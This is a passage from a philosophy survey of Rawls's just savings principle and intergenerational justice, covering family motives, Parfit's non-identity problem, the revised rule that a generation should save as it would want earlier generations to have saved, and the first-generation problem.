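Another objection is that family feeling is not universal. Partridge (1977), in *Rawls and Posterity*, points out that some people have no children, many of them because they worry about how future generations will live. He asks whether anyone represents these people in the original position, and whether they must pay taxes to benefit children they do not know. Many parents also never wanted to be parents. Rawls requires that someone in the present generation care about each member of the next, which Partridge says is plainly false in actual life. (The assumption would be even less safe for created minds.) He also thinks family feeling would produce the wrong kind of saving. For example, a land baron who loved only his own descendants might turn Yellowstone into a permanent private enclave for his family.

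Most of these objections fail against Rawls because they treat the parties' feelings as those of citizens. Forrester says that many readers thought Rawls slipped between the two. The parties do not know whether they have children. They choose a principle with the assumed concern in mind, and it then binds everyone, including citizens who dislike children, just as the principle of religious liberty binds citizens who dislike other religions. In real life, a childless taxpayer should act from her sense of justice. The parties would not approve of the land baron either, since none of them knows whether her descendants would be inside the fence.

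Partridge's formal objection is stronger. Rawls does not let the parties design principles to advance their own cause, and Partridge argues that being the head of a family is a particular cause that some people share and others do not. Rawls's looser requirement, that each party care about someone in the next generation, also covers a devoted teacher or an aunt, but it still gives the parties one kind of attachment when they are supposed to know nothing of their own attachments.

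### Duties about later people and duties to them

In Hubin's own repair, the parties feel no affection in the original position. They know which generation they belong to, and they know from psychology that people in their society tend to treat their children's interests as partly their own. A party reasons that if she agrees to save and turns out to have no children, she has lost relatively little, unless the saving causes terrible hardship. If she refuses and turns out to love her children, the extra goods will do little to console her for the barren world her children must live in. So the parties agree to treat the next generation's interests as if they were those of people now alive, except where this would cause severe hardship.

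This removes the special assumption, but it changes who has the claim. Suppose a man promises his neighbour that he will feed her dog while she is away. His duty concerns the dog, but he owes it to the neighbour, who can complain if he forgets and can release him if she changes her mind. Hubin thinks later people are in the dog's position. We have duties of justice regarding them, but we owe those duties to our contemporaries, who would suffer if their children had to live in a ruined world. He finds it very hard to make sense of owing something now to someone who is not yet a person. Where no living person's interests are involved, he thinks we have only a duty of beneficence.

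On this account, if all the living agreed to release one another, they could use up everything without injustice. Hubin accepts that if people had no concern even for the next generation, they would have no duty of justice with regard to it. Most people would say instead that those whom nobody loves most need justice to protect them.

Rawls's family motive invites the same reading. If the parties save because they love their children, the agreement protects what the parents want, and the children benefit only because their parents want it. Rawls did not intend this, since he held that people in different generations have duties to one another. His best reply depends on the other description he gave in 1971, of the parties as deputies for continuing lines of claims. A deputy speaks for people who have claims of their own, as a guardian does for a child in court. This fits well with Barry's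 later comparison, reported by Forster, between Rawls's treatment of future people and the way adults owe duties of justice to children. But a guardian does not have to love the child, and she does not stop representing its interests after a set number of years. If the parties are deputies for a whole line, Rawls's assumption of family sentiment looks unnecessary, and it is hard to see why their goodwill might extend over only two generations.

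Hubin has another argument, which would also count against the deputy picture. Earlier people have all the power over later ones, so they lack the rough equality that Rawls's circumstances of justice require. Hubin concludes that the relation between distant generations is like that between benefactor and beneficiary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that Barry also stressed this imbalance of power in 1977. Rawls can reply that later people will have the two moral powers, but then the circumstances of justice cannot also decide who has a claim.

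Hubin also asked why the parties should not assume that their predecessors, too, complied with the chosen principle. English made a proposal of this kind in *Justice between generations* (1977).

### A need to care about what lasts

Partridge kept the present time of entry interpretation but looked for a better motive than family feeling. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had argued that Rawls needed no motive at all, because parties who must choose one rule for people at every time could not choose to let each generation consume everything. Partridge agreed that this produces a principle in theory. But he thought the parties would want some assurance that real people will save, since the dead and the unborn cannot punish the living for failing to do so.

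He finds it in what he calls self-transcendence, a basic need to care about people, places, institutions and ideals outside oneself that one hopes will flourish after one's death. He gives several grounds for this need. When something matters to people, they come to feel that it matters in itself, and so want it to last. They know that they will die, and they leave bequests and found trusts such as the Nobel Prize partly to extend their influence. He also draws on George Herbert Mead and John Dewey, who held that a self develops only through social life. Finally, he says that people who care about nothing beyond themselves become alienated, and that wealth cannot make up for this.

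Partridge brings this need into the original position through self-respect, which Rawls already counted among the most important primary goods. If nobody can keep their self-respect without lasting concerns, the parties will want to protect such concerns whatever else they want. They do not know whether they will care about a church, a forest or a branch of science, but they know that every such cause needs people with the resources, health and liberty to carry it on. They therefore have reason to preserve those general conditions. Partridge calls the resulting duty "just provision". It covers studying the long-range effects of policies, avoiding harmful ones and looking after the natural environment.

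This improves on the family motive because it includes people without children, has no fixed limit of two generations, and draws on something that was on Rawls's list from the start. Rawls could fairly say that the basis for it was already in his own book, which describes human beings as sharing final ends and valuing common institutions for their own sake.

The need may not be as universal as Partridge claims. Many people seem to live contentedly for their friends and their work without much thought for the next century, and the psychology he cites shows at most that people need to care about something outside themselves, which may not have to outlive them by long. Partridge also admits that he cannot supply a clear principle for how much to save. The parties would have to weigh their need for lasting causes against their other interests, much as the first generation in the example weighed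 its successor's utility at 0.6 or 1. Hubin's question about who has the claim also applies here. The parties provide for later people because the living need something lasting to care about, so if people could keep their self-respect without it, the parties would lose their reason to provide for anyone after them.

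## 1975 to 2017: people whose existence depends on the choice

The philosophers who argued over the family motive disagreed about why anyone should save, but they mostly assumed that saving makes later people better off than they would otherwise have been. This is usually false for people in the distant future, because if earlier generations had saved less, different people would have existed instead.

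### A choice that is worse for nobody

In *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm cell. If your mother had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have grown from different cells and been someone else. Parfit argues that this holds on every plausible view of what makes someone the person they are. He quotes a woman who finds it fascinating to wonder who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and he answers "No one".

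Economic policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. These effects spread from one generation to the next, and Parfit thinks it plausible that after three centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

In his main example, a community must choose whether to conserve or use up certain resources. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries, because they have to find substitutes. The figures are invented.

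| Policy | Quality of life for three centuries | Quality of life afterwards | Who lives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 50 | 60 | Group C |
| Depletion | 55 | 30 | Group D |

Suppose the community chooses Depletion, and that a life at 30 is hard but worth living. The people in Group D have not lost 30 units each, because they would not have existed under Conservation and so could never have had 60. Depletion has benefited them if bringing someone into existence can be a benefit, and otherwise it has neither harmed nor benefited them. Either way, the choice is worse for nobody who ever lives. Most people still think there is something wrong with it, and the non-identity problem is to explain what.

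Some philosophers have concluded that nothing is wrong with it, which Parfit finds very implausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, classical utilitarians think they have an easy answer, because they add up well-being regardless of whose it is. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, rejects the problem's starting point by defending a looser idea of identity, on which the same child could have been born either healthy or with a genetic impairment. That may help with a couple deciding when to conceive, but it helps less with Depletion. The great-grandparents of someone in Group D might never have met under Conservation, so nobody in Group C is an obvious candidate for being that person.

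Another answer is that people in Group D have a right to a decent share of resources. Parfit tests appeals of this kind with a letter to *The Times*. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote angrily that his mother was 14 when he was born, and that his early years had been hard but his life was well worth living. If he had a right to a better start, his mother could not have respected it, since she could not have had *him* when she was older. He was also glad that she had him, so he would presumably waive the right. Parfit admits that some people in a depleted world would not waive theirs, and that their rights may therefore provide some objection to depletion.

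In *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, Cormack (2019) argues that we can wrong future people without harming them. This suits Rawls's theory, in which a citizen can complain that her institutions violate fair principles without showing that she would have been better off under different ones. But fair principles are whatever the parties in the original position would choose, so the non-identity problem arises again there.

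### What kind of choice a savings principle is

Parfit sorts choices by whether they affect who will live and how many.

| Kind of choice | Same people in both outcomes? | Same number in both outcomes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | Yes | Yes | Leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later |
| Same number | No | Yes | Depletion, if it does not affect the size of the population |
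| Different number | No | No | Paying couples to have more children |

Leaving broken glass in the wood is easy to condemn because the child it cuts would otherwise have walked through unhurt. Parfit proposes a principle he calls Q: if the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Under Q, Depletion is bad even if it has no victims. But Q does not apply when the numbers differ, and Parfit looked for a general theory that would cover both kinds of choice but did not find one.

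A savings principle is at least a same-number choice. In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) imagines that Generations A and B agree to save at a very high rate. Generation A therefore travels less and invests in green technology. A man who would have worked in a coal mine works at a wind energy plant instead, meets his wife there, and has different children. Who belongs to Generation B thus depends on the principle that Generation B helped choose.

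Saving can also affect how many people there are. The philosopher David Heyd points out in *Genethics* (1992) that a generation can leave each of its children well off by having fewer of them, as well as by saving more. Suppose a generation is going to leave capital worth 1,000 to 100 successors, which comes to 10 each. If it wants them to have 12 each, it can save another 200 or have about 83 children. Heyd objects that Rawls's account of saving takes the size of the population as given, when a society can change that size to meet its obligation to the next generation.

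Even so, Parfit says in his last paper, from 2017, that we can often ignore an act's effect on the number of future people, because we usually cannot predict whether the act will increase or reduce that number. We can much more easily predict that an act will change who those people are. On this view, we can treat an ordinary investment decision as a same-number choice, but not a population policy or a savings plan that depends on a lower birth rate.

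### Rawls on how many people there should be

Rawls did consider population size. He objected that classical utilitarianism, which maximises total well-being, can favour ever larger and worse-off populations. He thought the parties would prefer the average principle, which maximises well-being per person, to the classical one.

Rawls imagines someone who has to choose which of several societies to join. If she knows her own talents, she can estimate how she would do in each. If she knows nothing about herself and assumes that she is equally likely to turn out to be any member of a society, her expected well-being there is the average of its members' well-being. Rawls considers the average principle the best utilitarian rival to his own two principles, but he does not accept this reasoning as a whole, because the parties have no evidence that their chances are equal. He does say, however,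 that there is no essential difference between this newcomer and the parties, who already have a place in some society.

In both cases the chooser is certain to exist. Three invented populations show how much depends on this. B has twice as many people as A, and each is worse off than the people in A but has more than half as much. Z has a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. The last column gives the prospects of someone who is one of 10,000 possible people, all equally likely to exist, and counts never existing as zero.

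| Population | People | Well-being of each | Total | Prospect if certain to exist | Prospect if merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Z | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Parties who are certain to exist choose A and the average principle, while parties who may never exist choose Z and the total principle, because a larger population gives them a better chance of getting any life at all. The preference for Z is a small version of what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the total principle ranks above it some much larger population in which every life is barely worth living.

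Parfit objects that Rawls's method loses its impartiality if the parties assume that they will exist whatever they choose. Choosing on that assumption is like choosing a principle that disadvantages women while knowing that one is a man. Heyd similarly argues that the parties are comparing a large society that includes them with a smaller one that may leave some of them out, rather than two societies in which they might live.

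### Who could take part in the agreement

Rawls had rejected a general assembly of everyone who will ever live because it was too hard to imagine. Non-identity provides a better reason to reject it. Who will ever live depends on the principle the assembly chooses, so we cannot know who should attend before it has chosen. Suppose Clara will be born in 2200 if saving is strict, and David will be born instead if it is lax. If Clara attends and the assembly votes for lax saving, she will never exist, and so could not have attended. Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that we cannot coherently imagine such an assembly choosing. Heyd also thinks the obstacle is logical and not a failure of imagination.

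One possible reply is that the original position is only a thought experiment, so a vote there cannot prevent anyone's birth. Finneron-Burns considers a version of this, in which earlier generations may not have followed the principle that the parties choose. She answers that it works only if the principle takes effect from the parties' own generation onwards. Full compliance also blocks it, because the parties must assume that every generation has followed whatever they agree on. (Gustafsson and Mogensen later got round the difficulty by having the parties treat their choice as evidence of what happened, not as a cause of it.)

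The present time of entry interpretation avoids Clara's problem. If all the parties belong to one generation and their choice affects only what comes after them, nothing they decide can undo their own births. This is an advantage of Rawls's 1971 version, though he did not argue for it on these grounds. The drawback is that self-interested parties have no reason to save. Rawls added family ties to give them one, but those ties were meant for descendants who would exist anyway. A father can care about his son, whoever that son turns out to be, but as Heyd points out, that concern does not settle whether to have a son.

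Rawls later proposed that the parties should adopt the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed, but this test brings the problem back. Finneron-Burns notes that Stephen Gardiner (2009) calls this test the Constraint Principle, and that it keeps the parties self-interested. But even if the parties all belong to one generation, they are now choosing how their own ancestors behave, so their choice affects who belongs to that generation.

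### Letting possible people in

The remaining way to make the parties impartial about existence is to hide from them whether they will exist. R. M. Hare preferred this version because it does not exclude possible people. Gustafsson and Mogensen list Gregory Kavka's 1975 article on Rawls's treatment of average and total utility among the discussions of whether some of the parties could be merely possible people.

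Brian Barry (1989), as Finneron-Burns reports, doubted that it made sense to choose principles for the benefit of people most of whom will never exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen add that this gives people who will never live under the principles a say in choosing them, when the idea of the contract is that people choose the principles that will govern them. Finneron-Burns thinks the choice can still be impartial even if some of the people who made it never exist. Similarly, if the parties did not know their sex and chose a principle that was good for women, it would not matter if they all turned out to be men.

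The more serious difficulty is the zero in the table, which treats never existing as an outcome that someone can compare with being alive. Parfit thinks that nobody can suppose, about the world as it really is, that she might never exist, and so it makes no sense to ask which principle it would be rational to choose on that supposition. His argument seems right about someone who is actually thinking about the question, since she must exist to think about it. But the parties already have to suppose things that are false of them, and Finneron-Burns cites Gardiner among several philosophers who do not rule out reasoning about people who might never exist.

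Rawls, writing about actual people, gave a reason to distrust such comparisons. He argued that we cannot judge what it is worth to be another person, with that person's character and aims, unless we have aims of our own to judge by. Someone who never exists has no aims, so there is no obvious way to say whether Clara gains by having a life worth 6, or by how much.

Even if the comparison makes sense, the parties may choose badly, and Tim Mulgan thinks they could go to either of two extremes. Suppose that in any large population a few people suffer so much that their lives are worse than never existing. Very cautious parties would then choose a world without people, because only that is sure to avoid such a life. Maximin gives the same result if never existing counts as zero and the worst lives count as less. If no life is worse than never existing, maximin cannot decide between populations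 that leave some possible people out, since never existing is the worst outcome in each. Parties who want the best chance of a life worth living would choose an enormous population, as in Z. Finneron-Burns rejects both extremes because she thinks there should be some people but not as many as possible.

Barry was sympathetic to leaving out people who will never be born, but he saw a problem with doing it by stipulation. If they have no claims, an argument should show it, and we should not assume it when deciding who takes part.

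### Trustees

Perhaps the parties could be trustees for the people the principles affect, each acting for someone in the future without knowing who it will be. If each trustee represents a particular person, Clara's problem returns, because her trustee may choose principles under which she never exists. Finneron-Burns therefore considers trustees who represent whoever comes to exist.

She gives two reasons why Rawls would reject them. He wants the parties to avoid agreements that they could not bear to keep, and trustees will not have to live under what they agree to, so they may take risks with other people's lives that they would not take with their own. If we stipulate that they are too responsible to do this, they begin to look like the impartial spectator whose approval Rawls refused to make the standard of justice. Gustafsson and Mogensen also object that Rawls describes fair terms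 as something agreed to by the people who cooperate under them. (They think that trustees could work out, as the parties themselves could, that they act for the first generation.)

The worry about keeping the agreement does not seem decisive. A guardian can ask whether a child could live with a decision, even if the guardian will not have to. Rawls had also called the parties deputies for continuing lines of claims, so he was not always opposed to representation. The more serious problem is that trustees need to know what they are protecting. If they act for whoever comes to exist, they can compare the conditions in which people will live, but they cannot determine from this how many people there should be.

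### Outside justice altogether

Heyd concludes in *Genethics* that decisions to create people are not questions of justice. The veil of ignorance can hide a person's sex, wealth and generation, but the parties have to know that they exist, so they cannot choose impartially between principles that determine who exists. He adds that a society cannot distribute existence the way it divides a scarce good such as farmland among people who want it, because nobody is waiting to receive a life and so nobody can be given too little of it.

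Justice still has a role in his account, because having children affects people who are already alive. They can ask how to share the costs of schools, or whether it is fair to limit the size of families. But in his view, people whose existence is still undecided have no rights or representatives in the matter. He later defended a strict version of this view in the collection *Harming Future Persons*, where he called it a "lesser theoretical evil".

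Heyd tests the limits of Rawls's theory with a society that could either double its population in 35 years and at best keep its present level of justice, or stop growing and become much more just. Most people would prefer the second policy. Heyd says that a theory based on what is owed to individuals cannot explain why, because a more just society is valuable only to the people who live in it, and who those people are depends on the policy. To favour the second policy, Rawls would have to treat the progress of justice as a goal in its own right.

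This is a good argument against using the original position to decide whether there should be another generation, but it is harder to accept for saving. Heyd wants Rawls's theory to still cover how to share resources with people who will exist anyway, but on his own account savings and births are closely connected, and a savings principle also changes who is born. If justice covered only people whose existence does not depend on the choice, it could not condemn Depletion for what it does to people three centuries later. The living could leave those people almost nothing, and the more their choice affected everyone's lives, the more certain it would be that the victims had no complaint.

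### Interests that anyone would have

In *Being Fair to Future People* (2007), Jeffrey Reiman replies in Rawls's own terms. Reiman limits the original position to people who do or will exist, because only they have interests. But behind the veil of ignorance they don't know which particular people they are, so they have no reason to prefer a policy because it would bring one individual into existence rather than another. They protect the interests that whoever is born would have, such as health, liberty, education and enough to live on.

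In the case of Depletion, a party who might live in the later centuries compares a life at 60 with a life at 30. She might instead live in the first three centuries and lose 5 through Conservation, but that is small beside a possible loss of 30, so she has good reason to choose Conservation. She does not have to imagine that the same individual would live under both policies. Similarly, a fire code protects whoever lives in a building. A builder who ignored the code could not defend himself by saying that a safer building would have cost more and attracted different tenants.

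This fits Rawls's principles, which refer to people in social positions and not to named individuals. Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that this does not turn the parties themselves into representatives, but Reiman's reply does not need them to be. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar view by another route. She decides that no plausible set of parties can deal with future people, a subject she took up again in a 2017 article, and turns to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. In this theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The reasons for rejecting a principle must be ones that anyone in a given position would have, so we do not need to know who will occupy it.

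Reiman's parties still assume, as Parfit objected, that they will exist, but in a same-number choice this assumption doesn't change what they prefer. If *N* out of *M* possible people will live under either policy, each has the same chance of existing, *N*/*M*, whichever policy the parties choose. That chance lowers both prospects in the same proportion, so parties who were unsure whether they would exist would also prefer 60 to 30. Parfit made his objection while discussing how many people there should be, and it is still sound for that question. But Reiman's reply succeeds for ordinary decisions about saving, where nobody can predict the effect on numbers.

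The reply gives poor guidance when the populations differ in size. Anyone who is born would rather have 10 than 6, so the parties will prefer 100 people at 10 to 200 people at 6, and one person at 11 to a million people at 10. The reply also gives no reason to avoid a world with no people, since such a world leaves nobody's interests unprotected. The parties could rule out some populations by agreeing on a minimum that each must provide for its members, but this would not tell them which of the rest to choose.

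On Reiman's account, someone in Group D can complain about a policy even though she would never have lived without it. She has less than a fair principle would have provided for anyone in her place, and she is the one who has to live with the shortage. Her complaint implies that it would have been better if other people had existed instead of her. Parfit thinks we can accept this kind of claim, even about ourselves, without regretting that we were born. Some people in Group D may be glad of the policy and waive their claims, but they cannot waive the claims of the others.

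How much such people can claim depends on the savings principle. Parfit describes a milder form of Depletion, in which people in the later centuries live much better than we do now, though not as well as others would have lived under Conservation. He thinks no plausible theory of rights would condemn this, and that the objection has to come from a duty to do good. Rawls would probably agree if just institutions were secure, since his principle does not require a society to keep getting richer once they are. He would object on grounds of justice if Depletion left people too poor to maintain those institutions.

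The reply also assumes that a policy can change who is born without changing what they need. Conservation and Depletion produce different individuals, but all of them will be human beings who need clean water, schooling and protection from violence. Their aims may be very different, as long as the same primary goods are useful for pursuing them. This assumption is reasonable for an energy policy but less secure when parents choose between embryos. Suppose one embryo would become a deaf child. Some deaf adults regard deafness as part of belonging to a community and not as a loss, so someone has to decide whether hearing is an interest everyone would have before the parties can apply the test. Heyd asks whether genetic engineering might one day create people with different primary goods, although Rawls does not allow the parties to negotiate what counts as a primary good. If a choice determines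 what later people need as well as who they are, as it could with created minds, the parties cannot use those needs as a fixed standard for judging the choice.

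## 1977 to 2024: saving as one would want earlier generations to have saved

A party who protects the interests that anyone would have still needs a reason to protect them in later generations. In 1971 Rawls found that reason in family affection. Jane English thought his theory didn't need family affection, and in *Justice between generations* she derived a duty to save from self-interest and an assumption already in the theory. According to *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she had studied with Rawls at Harvard and died at 31 while climbing the Matterhorn, a year after the paper came out.

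### English's argument

English shared many of the usual objections to the family motive. She wrote that unless we know how strongly heads of families care, we cannot tell whether they would "starve to death to send their children to college" or merely drive a Datsun instead of a Buick. She also complained, in a line Picchio quotes, that Rawls had in effect "built into the premises of the theory" the saving that the theory should have justified.

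Her own argument starts from full compliance by the dead as well as the living. The parties should assume that "other generations save according to just principles, too", so a party who considers a rule of no saving must suppose that her ancestors followed it and left her nothing. In the earlier example, the party has 90 if everyone saves and 60 if nobody does, so she agrees to save although she cares only about herself.

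Rawls had asked what the parties should do given whatever their ancestors did. English asks which rule they would prefer to live under if it had always been in force, which is how the parties reason about everything else. When they consider religious liberty, they imagine growing up in a society where everyone already has it, rather than taking past persecution as fixed and asking whether tolerance would benefit them from now on.

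Brandstedt disagrees. He points out that Rawls assumed full compliance from the start and still got the zero-saving result. In his view, the assumption covers only the people making the agreement, who are all alive at the same time, so what earlier generations did doesn't affect whether the agreement is fair. But Rawls applied the assumption more widely in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, where the parties suppose that every other generation, past or future, saves "in accordance with the same criterion" (quoted in Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*).

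English also went further than Rawls ever did. According to the forum post, she wanted people from different generations to take part in the choice, and she let the difference principle apply between generations. She used its lexical form, which first raises the worst-off group as far as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. This principle seemed earlier to forbid all saving because we treated each generation as a single unit, but if we divide generations into rich and poor, it can require the rich to save. In this invented case, 20 is the most any policy can secure for the poor of the first generation.

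| Plan | First generation, poor | First generation, rich | Second generation, poor | Second generation, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich do not save | 20 | 60 | 22 | 65 |
| The rich save | 20 | 54 | 30 | 70 |

The worst-off group has 20 under either plan, so the principle ranks the plans by what the next group up has. That group has 22 under the first plan and 30 under the second, so the rich must save.

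English admitted that saving would be slow under this principle, because anything that can still help the poor of the first generation goes to them first. She expected a good deal of progress anyway, since it takes much less effort to oil machines and write down knowledge than to produce them again. The principle would also let later people help poorer earlier ones, for example through government borrowing that the later people repay. A society at subsistence level might never have to start saving. English thought this was correct, because progress and culture are valuable but are not entirely matters of justice. Rawls could not accept a duty this weak, since it might leave a society permanently too poor to run courts and schools.

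### Rawls's revised rule

Rawls adopted only the argument from compliance. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), in a passage that Gustafsson and Mogensen quote, he says that the correct principle is the one that members of any generation would adopt for themselves and would also want earlier generations to have followed, however far back. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he has the parties ask what share of society's output they would set aside as society grows richer, "should all previous generations have followed the same schedule". He credits the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, who suggested it to him in 1972, and notes that English later reached it independently.

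The change removes the family ties. Rawls still thought they were "not an unreasonable stipulation", but he had used them to alter the parties' motives in order to get a savings principle, and he found the new account simpler. The parties are again mutually disinterested, so the savings rate no longer depends on how much fathers love their sons.

Rawls kept nearly everything else, including the present time of entry interpretation, in which the parties in the original position all belong to the same generation, and a savings schedule that stops requiring net saving once just institutions are secure. He did not want to rule out a just society in the stationary state John Stuart Mill had described, where capital no longer grows.

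He also says the rule supports "legitimate complaints against our predecessors and legitimate expectations about our successors". This improves on Hubin's account, in which the living owe their duties about later people only to one another. Under the revised rule, a generation that inherits ruined schools can say its predecessors broke a principle that they too would have wanted others to follow.

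### What the parties are supposed to want

The word "want" causes trouble, however. Mogensen considers reading the rule as a two-step procedure. The parties first remove every principle that they would not want earlier generations to have followed, then choose from the rest in their own interest. If "want" means "prefer most", only very high savings rates remain after the first step, because a generation gains more when its ancestors save more. If it means "prefer to no saving", almost any positive rate remains, and parties who regard the past as fixed will then pick the lowest. The procedure therefore leads either to enormous sacrifices or to almost no saving.

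The solution is for the parties to make one choice instead of two. They choose a single rule for every generation, including their own, and consider both what they would give up and what they would gain under it. Picchio suspects that Rawls drew partly on the economist Edmund Phelps, who described a "golden rule of accumulation" in 1961. Phelps's rule is the savings rate that gives each generation the most to consume if all generations keep to it.

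A simple model shows the effect. Suppose income is proportional to the cube root of capital, and all capital wears out within a generation. If every generation saves the same share of its income, income eventually settles at 100 times the square root of that share (in suitable units).

| Share saved by every generation | Income | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 32 | 28 |
| One third | 58 | 38 |
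| 60 per cent | 77 | 31 |
| 90 per cent | 95 | 9 |

A party who did not have to save would look only at income and want her ancestors to have saved 90 per cent or more, but one who has to save the same share as they did looks at the last column and prefers one third. She would prefer a still lower rate if she might belong to an early generation, before the capital has built up. If her income were 20, saving a third would leave her 13 to live on. Rawls's schedule allows for this by setting lower saving rates for poor societies.

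In this model accumulation stops by itself, because at a saving rate of one third all the saving goes to replace worn-out capital. But it stops at the level of capital that gives people the most to consume, which may be far above the level that just institutions need.

Parfit's work on identity raises another difficulty. A woman who is glad to be alive might want her ancestors to have saved exactly as they did, since otherwise she would not have been born. Mogensen points out that whatever savings happened to occur would then count as just, which is absurd. Nor can the parties simply pretend that they would have existed anyway, because Rawls says they should not reason from false premises. Reiman's approach gives a reply that does not need this pretence. The parties want the rule as people who will occupy some generation or other, and they judge it by the interests that anyone in that position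 would have. Gratitude for one's own birth is not among those interests, because it depends on who one is, and the veil hides that. (Mogensen has a different solution, in which the parties treat their choice as evidence of what their ancestors did.)

Several critics also find the revised rule as ad hoc as the family ties. Mogensen notes that Rawls imposes no such condition on the other principles. Brandstedt adds that the condition serves only to solve the savings problem, and that it requires the parties to have a particular desire, while decision theory usually takes people's desires as given. Both complaints have much less force if, instead of being added from outside, the condition only spells out full compliance, because the parties already want the benefits of a rule that everyone has followed.

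Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), tries to show that a different requirement in Rawls's theory rules out a policy of saving nothing. Rawls excludes any principle that would defeat itself if everyone acted on it, or that makes sense only when others follow a different one. Mogensen and Brandstedt both reply that a rule of no saving passes this test. Every generation could save nothing without contradiction, and Rawls's original argument was that each does better by not saving, whatever the others do. Nearly everyone would be worse off if no generation saved, but that is an objection to the rule only if the parties compare whole histories in which everyone follows the same rule, and that comparison comes from the requirement of full compliance.

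Asking what one would want everyone to have done also sounds like Kant. Brandstedt reports that Brian Barry thought this Kantian side of Rawls conflicted with the side taken from Hume, on which justice arises between people of roughly equal power who can benefit one another. The revised rule clearly belongs to the Kantian side, since a generation can have a complaint against its predecessors without having power over them.

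### The generation that pays and receives nothing

The first generation cannot benefit from full compliance by earlier generations, because there were none. In Rawls's 1971 account, it could accept the savings principle out of love for its children. Rawls removed this reason when he dropped family ties, and the parties cannot rule out that they belong to the first generation. Picchio says Rawls seems to assume they do not, which would be another ad hoc stipulation.

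Attas thinks the problem is contrived. A first generation seems mythical to him, and he says the real problem is the loss we would suffer in moving from an unjust society that saves nothing to a just one that saves. Picchio answers that this would turn the whole accumulation phase into a transition to justice, although Rawls meant the savings principle for a society that already follows his principles. He also points out that the first generation could be the first people to start a fair system of cooperation and give up some consumption for those who come later, rather than the first human beings. Gustafsson and Mogensen add that it may be vague which of our remote ancestors were the first to owe one another justice, but that this does not mean that none were.

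Picchio's own reply uses the following figures. A level of 5 is enough for just institutions. The last row describes his "positive savings principle", which requires each generation to leave its successors richer than itself.

| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's schedule | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive savings | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

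Maximin selects no saving, because the worst outcome is then 2 instead of 1. But Picchio argues that Rawls's own conditions for using maximin do not hold here. The parties have much to gain above the level they can guarantee, and they could live with the worst outcome, since the schedule requires little saving from a poor generation. They cannot maximise their expected income either, because they don't know how many generations there will be and so cannot assign a probability to being the first.

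He therefore proposes maximax, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best. He thinks it reasonable when the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, can gain a lot above a guaranteed level, and could accept even the worst outcome. A plan that starved early generations would fail the last condition. Under Rawls's schedule the best outcome is 5, while not saving gives 2, so the parties agree to save even though they might be the first generation.

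Maximax then bypasses Rawls's schedule and leads directly to positive savings, as Picchio intends. But it also seems to favor a much less attractive arrangement, in which every earlier generation lives at 1 so that the last can be fabulously rich. Nobody starves, and the best outcome is better than under any other rule. Picchio replies that the parties can imagine being the first generation but not the last, because Rawls sees society as cooperation that continues across generations, and we normally cannot know that a generation will be the last.

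This reply rules out that plan but not a similar one in which the first hundred generations live at 1 and all later ones live at 50 on the proceeds. This plan has no last generation, and it ranks above Rawls's schedule under maximax. Picchio also objects that such plans let some generations benefit from the work of others without contributing their share. That seems right, but the objection appeals to fairness and does not come from maximax.

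The parties do not need such a bold rule to answer the first-generation objection. They could compare how much they might regret each choice. If they refuse to save and turn out to be the third generation, they have 2 when they could have had 5. If they adopt Rawls's schedule and turn out to be the first, they have 1 when they could have had 2. The greatest possible regret is 3 if they refuse and 1 if they save, so parties who want to avoid large regrets will save. They can decide this without knowing any probabilities. The objection is decisive only for parties who use maximin, and in 1971 Rawls had refused to apply maximin to saving. Even if the parties have good reason to start saving, they still need a reason to stop at 5.

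### Saving and the worst off

Under this answer to the problem of the first generation, the parties accept a small loss if they turn out to be poor in return for a larger gain if they turn out to be rich. The difference principle normally forbids such exchanges. In *Just savings and the difference principle* (2003), the philosopher Steven Wall argues that Rawls's later account of saving conflicts with the difference principle, and that the foundation of that account gives us reason to prefer a less egalitarian principle.

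Two plans from the earlier table of three generations show the tension. One gives them 10, 10 and 10, and the other gives them 9, 13 and 18. Rawls wants the parties to choose the second plan. But if the same figures described three classes in one society, and no other arrangement were available, the difference principle would require 10, 10 and 10. A party who accepted the risk of having 9 when she did not know her generation would have to refuse it when she did not know her class.

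Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity. People in one society produce its wealth together, so the richer owe the poorer terms that benefit the poorer too. The generations in the table do not exchange anything in this way, and Rawls applies the difference principle only within a generation. By 2001 he had also stopped basing it mainly on maximin. These points explain why the two cases may call for different principles, so Rawls does not contradict himself. It is less clear that they would persuade the self-interested party in the example, who sees the same three numbers in both cases.

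In the article's 2017 reprint, Wall describes one way to reconcile the principles. We could treat both as applications of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike maximin, this view lets a large enough gain to better-off people outweigh a small loss to worse-off ones. The difference principle would follow from prioritarianism only if certain facts held.

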